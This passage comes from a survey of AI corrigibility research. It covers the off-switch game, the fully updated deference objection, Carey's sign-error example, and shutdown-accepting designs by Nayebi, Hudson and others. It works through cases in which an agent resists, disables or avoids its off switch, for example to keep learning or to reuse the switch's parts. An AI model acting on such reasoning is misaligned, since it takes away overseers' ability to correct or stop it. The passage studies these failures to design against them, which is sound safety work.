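With a standard deviation of 0.5, a 1 per cent error rate is enough to make the robot bypass its switch. A small penalty for waiting would have the same effect. Bypassing the switch is sometimes the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

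A designer could try to preserve deference by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In one set of simulations, this strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes the need for balance, since a robot that is too uncertain waits so often that it is of little use.

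### The objection from fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that uncertainty about goals does not solve the problem of shutdown. His objection is known as the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it and reproduces an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, one of the authors of the off-switch game. The argument has five steps:

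1. The agent accepts shutdown only because people's decisions tell it something about its goal.
2. It may be able to get the same information in other ways, such as asking questions or watching people, while it keeps running.
3. Once further evidence is not worth its cost, the agent acts on the average of the goals it still considers possible. It doesn't have to be certain.
4. If the designers chose the wrong rule for learning goals, this average may be far from what people want.
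5. A capable agent can foresee all this, so it has a reason to resist shutdown now, before it has finished learning.

For example, suppose an agent considers two goals equally likely to be right, and an outcome that is perfect for one is worthless for the other. If it guesses, it expects a value of 0.5. If it lets people switch it off and pursue their own plans, it expects 0.6 under either goal, so shutdown is better than guessing. But if it can resist shutdown, find out which goal is right and then pursue it, it expects almost 1. If people want something other than these two goals, the result could be worth nothing to them.

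The first step follows from the off-switch model, in which the robot has an incentive to wait because the human's choice carries information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede the second in their conclusion, where they write that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn, and only then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats the lack of such sources as a condition for deference, along with a well-calibrated agent and a sufficiently rational human. The third step is ordinary decision theory. The fourth is a claim about the learning rules people know how to write, and the fifth depends on what the agent can do and foresee. Yudkowsky argues informally for both.

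### If the agent has learned the right goal

Defenders of the approach reply that an agent with the right goal no longer needs to defer. In the last row of the table, if the robot's belief is well calibrated, a perfect human would stop it only about three times in 100,000, and the human loses an average of 0.000002 when the robot bypasses the switch. By the same reasoning, a controller can drop its excess caution once it has an accurate model of the tank. This reasoning is sound as long as the belief is right.

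Russell adds that a Bayesian agent becomes certain of a wrong goal only if its prior gives the right one a probability of zero. A small error might also do little harm, because if pursuing the learned goal gives people 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, they are probably still much better off than without the agent. Yudkowsky doubts that any rule people can currently state would come that close. He also argues that even with a perfect rule, people would be unable to stop the agent, although they would have no need to.

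Russell also questions whether resisting while learning is an attractive option. Even an agent that only wants to keep observing may be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, so it should announce its plan and let people decide. In the off-switch game, this argument holds if the agent trusts people to judge the plan correctly. But an agent that expects to understand people's goals better than they do may treat a request to stop as a mistake.

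According to *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, the crux is whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. A wide prior makes this less likely but does not rule it out. If the prior omits the right model, the agent can settle on a wrong one, as in the earlier cases of misspecification. Even if the prior includes the right goal, human behaviour may not identify it. Someone who often eats cake may want cake, or may want to lose weight and lack willpower. If both explanations predict the same behaviour, more observations of it will never separate them, just as data from one fixed feedback could not separate two different tanks. Once the agent has learned everything it can from this behaviour, its decision depends on what its designers assumed about human error.

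### A sign error in the reward

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can stop an agent from deferring even while it is still uncertain. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a human's goal from the human's behaviour.

In Carey's example, a risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$ to the human and a safe one is worth 1. The human knows whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, but the robot considers both equally likely. There is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers have made a sign error, in which case the robot thinks the risky action is worth $2 + 52\theta$. This is more than 1 for both values of $\theta$, so the robot takes the risky action whatever the human says. It is still uncertain about $\theta$, but that no longer affects its decision.

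The error and $\theta = 1$ coincide in 5 per cent of cases. Each of these cases loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other cases can add at most 1.9, so the human loses on average. An off switch that the robot may ignore does not help. If a separate mechanism forces the robot to obey the switch, the human can order the safe action and switch the robot off if it disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9.

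But the forced switch fails if the robot can avoid the states in which the switch works. Carey also considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, the robot shuts down even when its goal is right. If the reward only matches what the robot expects from continuing, its choice depends on trivial details. It obeys if avoiding the switch carries a small penalty, but it avoids the switch if doing so brings a small gain, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts.

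These examples prove that earlier theorems about deference do not hold when such errors occur, but they don't show how common the errors would be. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) later gave conditions under which a CIRL agent provably respects shutdown. Among other things, the agent must know what the human has observed, and the human must never request shutdown when it is not needed. Uncertainty about goals can therefore protect people while the agent is learning, if the agent's model of them is roughly right. It is a poor safeguard against mistakes in that model, which are among the main reasons for having an off switch.

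### Constraints that rank above the task

Some designs keep the agent cautious however much it learns, though they define the shutdown problem differently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) contrasts a broad definition by Soares and colleagues, who also wanted agents to repair broken safety measures and avoid deception, with a narrower one by Thornley. Thornley's definition requires the agent to shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, and to neither prevent nor cause the button press.

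One option is a lasting worst-case set, such as the one in Cohen and Hutter's agent. Another is a fixed robustness radius, which protects only against deviations within that radius. Carey favours a small module that can shut the system down even if the rest of the program is faulty. The module should be simple enough to verify, and the system must have no incentive to remove it. Carey leaves open how to build such a system.

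Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five separate scores and weights them by priority. In order, they reward deferring to the human, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The deference score is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting at once or shutting itself down. If the weights are $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_5$ and the task score lies between $-B$ and $B$, one of the conditions on the weights is

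$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5 .$$

Waiting then gains $2\alpha_1$, which is more than the agent could gain from lying, irreversible effects and the task together, so it waits no matter how certain it is about the task. Nayebi proves this for a single decision and extends the guarantee to many steps and to agents that create other agents. If the agent learns the scores imperfectly, the probability of a violation has an upper bound proportional to the error.

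The drawback is that the agent gives up its autonomy whenever it can wait, and somebody has to review its proposals. Obedience also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. To prove that the human benefits, Nayebi assumes that the human switches the agent off whenever its action would do more harm than shutdown, and that shutdown itself is not harmful on average. He also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate these rules after someone has hacked it, though checks over a limited period are possible.

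*The Law of Stop* (2026) discusses two related proposals. Benavoli and colleagues want the penalty for evading shutdown to be infinitely larger than any gain from the task, which requires an environment that stays safe when the agent stops. Conitzer suggests an agent whose main goal is to be switched off. This helps only if a shutdown leads developers to stop building stronger systems.

### Goals that accept correction

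In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) changes an agent's goal so that the agent gains nothing by resisting correction. The method first gives the agent a way to reject corrections without penalty. It then rewards each action by the value that action is predicted to have under the original goal if the agent rejects corrections, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The agent considers only this immediate reward, which already includes the predicted long-term value.

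Suppose a task is worth 10, disabling the switch costs 1, and the human is about to stop the agent.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Value under the new goal, with a bonus of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task and ignore the request to stop | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task and accept the request | 0 | 10.1 |
| Disable the switch, ignore any request | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the switch, accept any request | 9 | 9.1 |

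Under the new goal, the agent does the task and stops when asked, and it doesn't need to be unsure of anything. Hudson proves that the new goal removes the incentive to avoid corrections, and that the agent performs as well as before until it is corrected. The performance result assumes that the environment does not react to which goal the agent has.

The guarantee still allows the agent to disable the switch for its parts. If the parts were worth 1.5 to the task, disabling the switch would have a value of 10.5 under the original goal and 10.6 under the new one. The agent would then disable it, much as in Carey's example, without violating Hudson's definition. Hudson notes that designers have to make the agent worse off for interfering with the correction channel.

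In one simulated grid world, agents trained with this method usually accepted legitimate shutdown commands and disabled only illegitimate ones, while agents trained in four other ways almost never did both. In a second grid world, the method came closest to the intended behaviour, though a large reward for accepting corrections also worked well. These small tests don't show whether training would give a large language model such a goal. An extension covers agents that create other agents, but somebody has to define which actions count as creating one. People also have to notice a problem and send a useful correction before the damage is permanent.

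Thornley's approach uses incomplete preferences. *The Veto Variable* describes the agent as neutral between running for a shorter or a longer time, which requires no uncertainty about its objective. Hudson objects that an agent that ignores its influence on how long it runs may give too much weight to very unlikely events, and so perform badly or still resist shutdown. *The Veto Variable* also describes Christiano's informal suggestion that rewarding deference in training could make the deference stable.

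| Source of lasting caution | Main cost | What is proved |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case set (Cohen and Hutter) | Avoids harmless novelty; cannot be computed in general | The agent probably never causes a new event of a given class first |
| Ranked safety scores (Nayebi) | Waits for approval whenever it can; needs a vigilant human | Deference in the off-switch game, with error bounds |
| Transformed goal (Hudson) | Needs a correction channel that is costly to disrupt | No incentive to avoid corrections; equal performance until one arrives |
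| Small shutdown module (Carey) | Needs a system with no incentive to bypass it | Examples of how simple versions fail |
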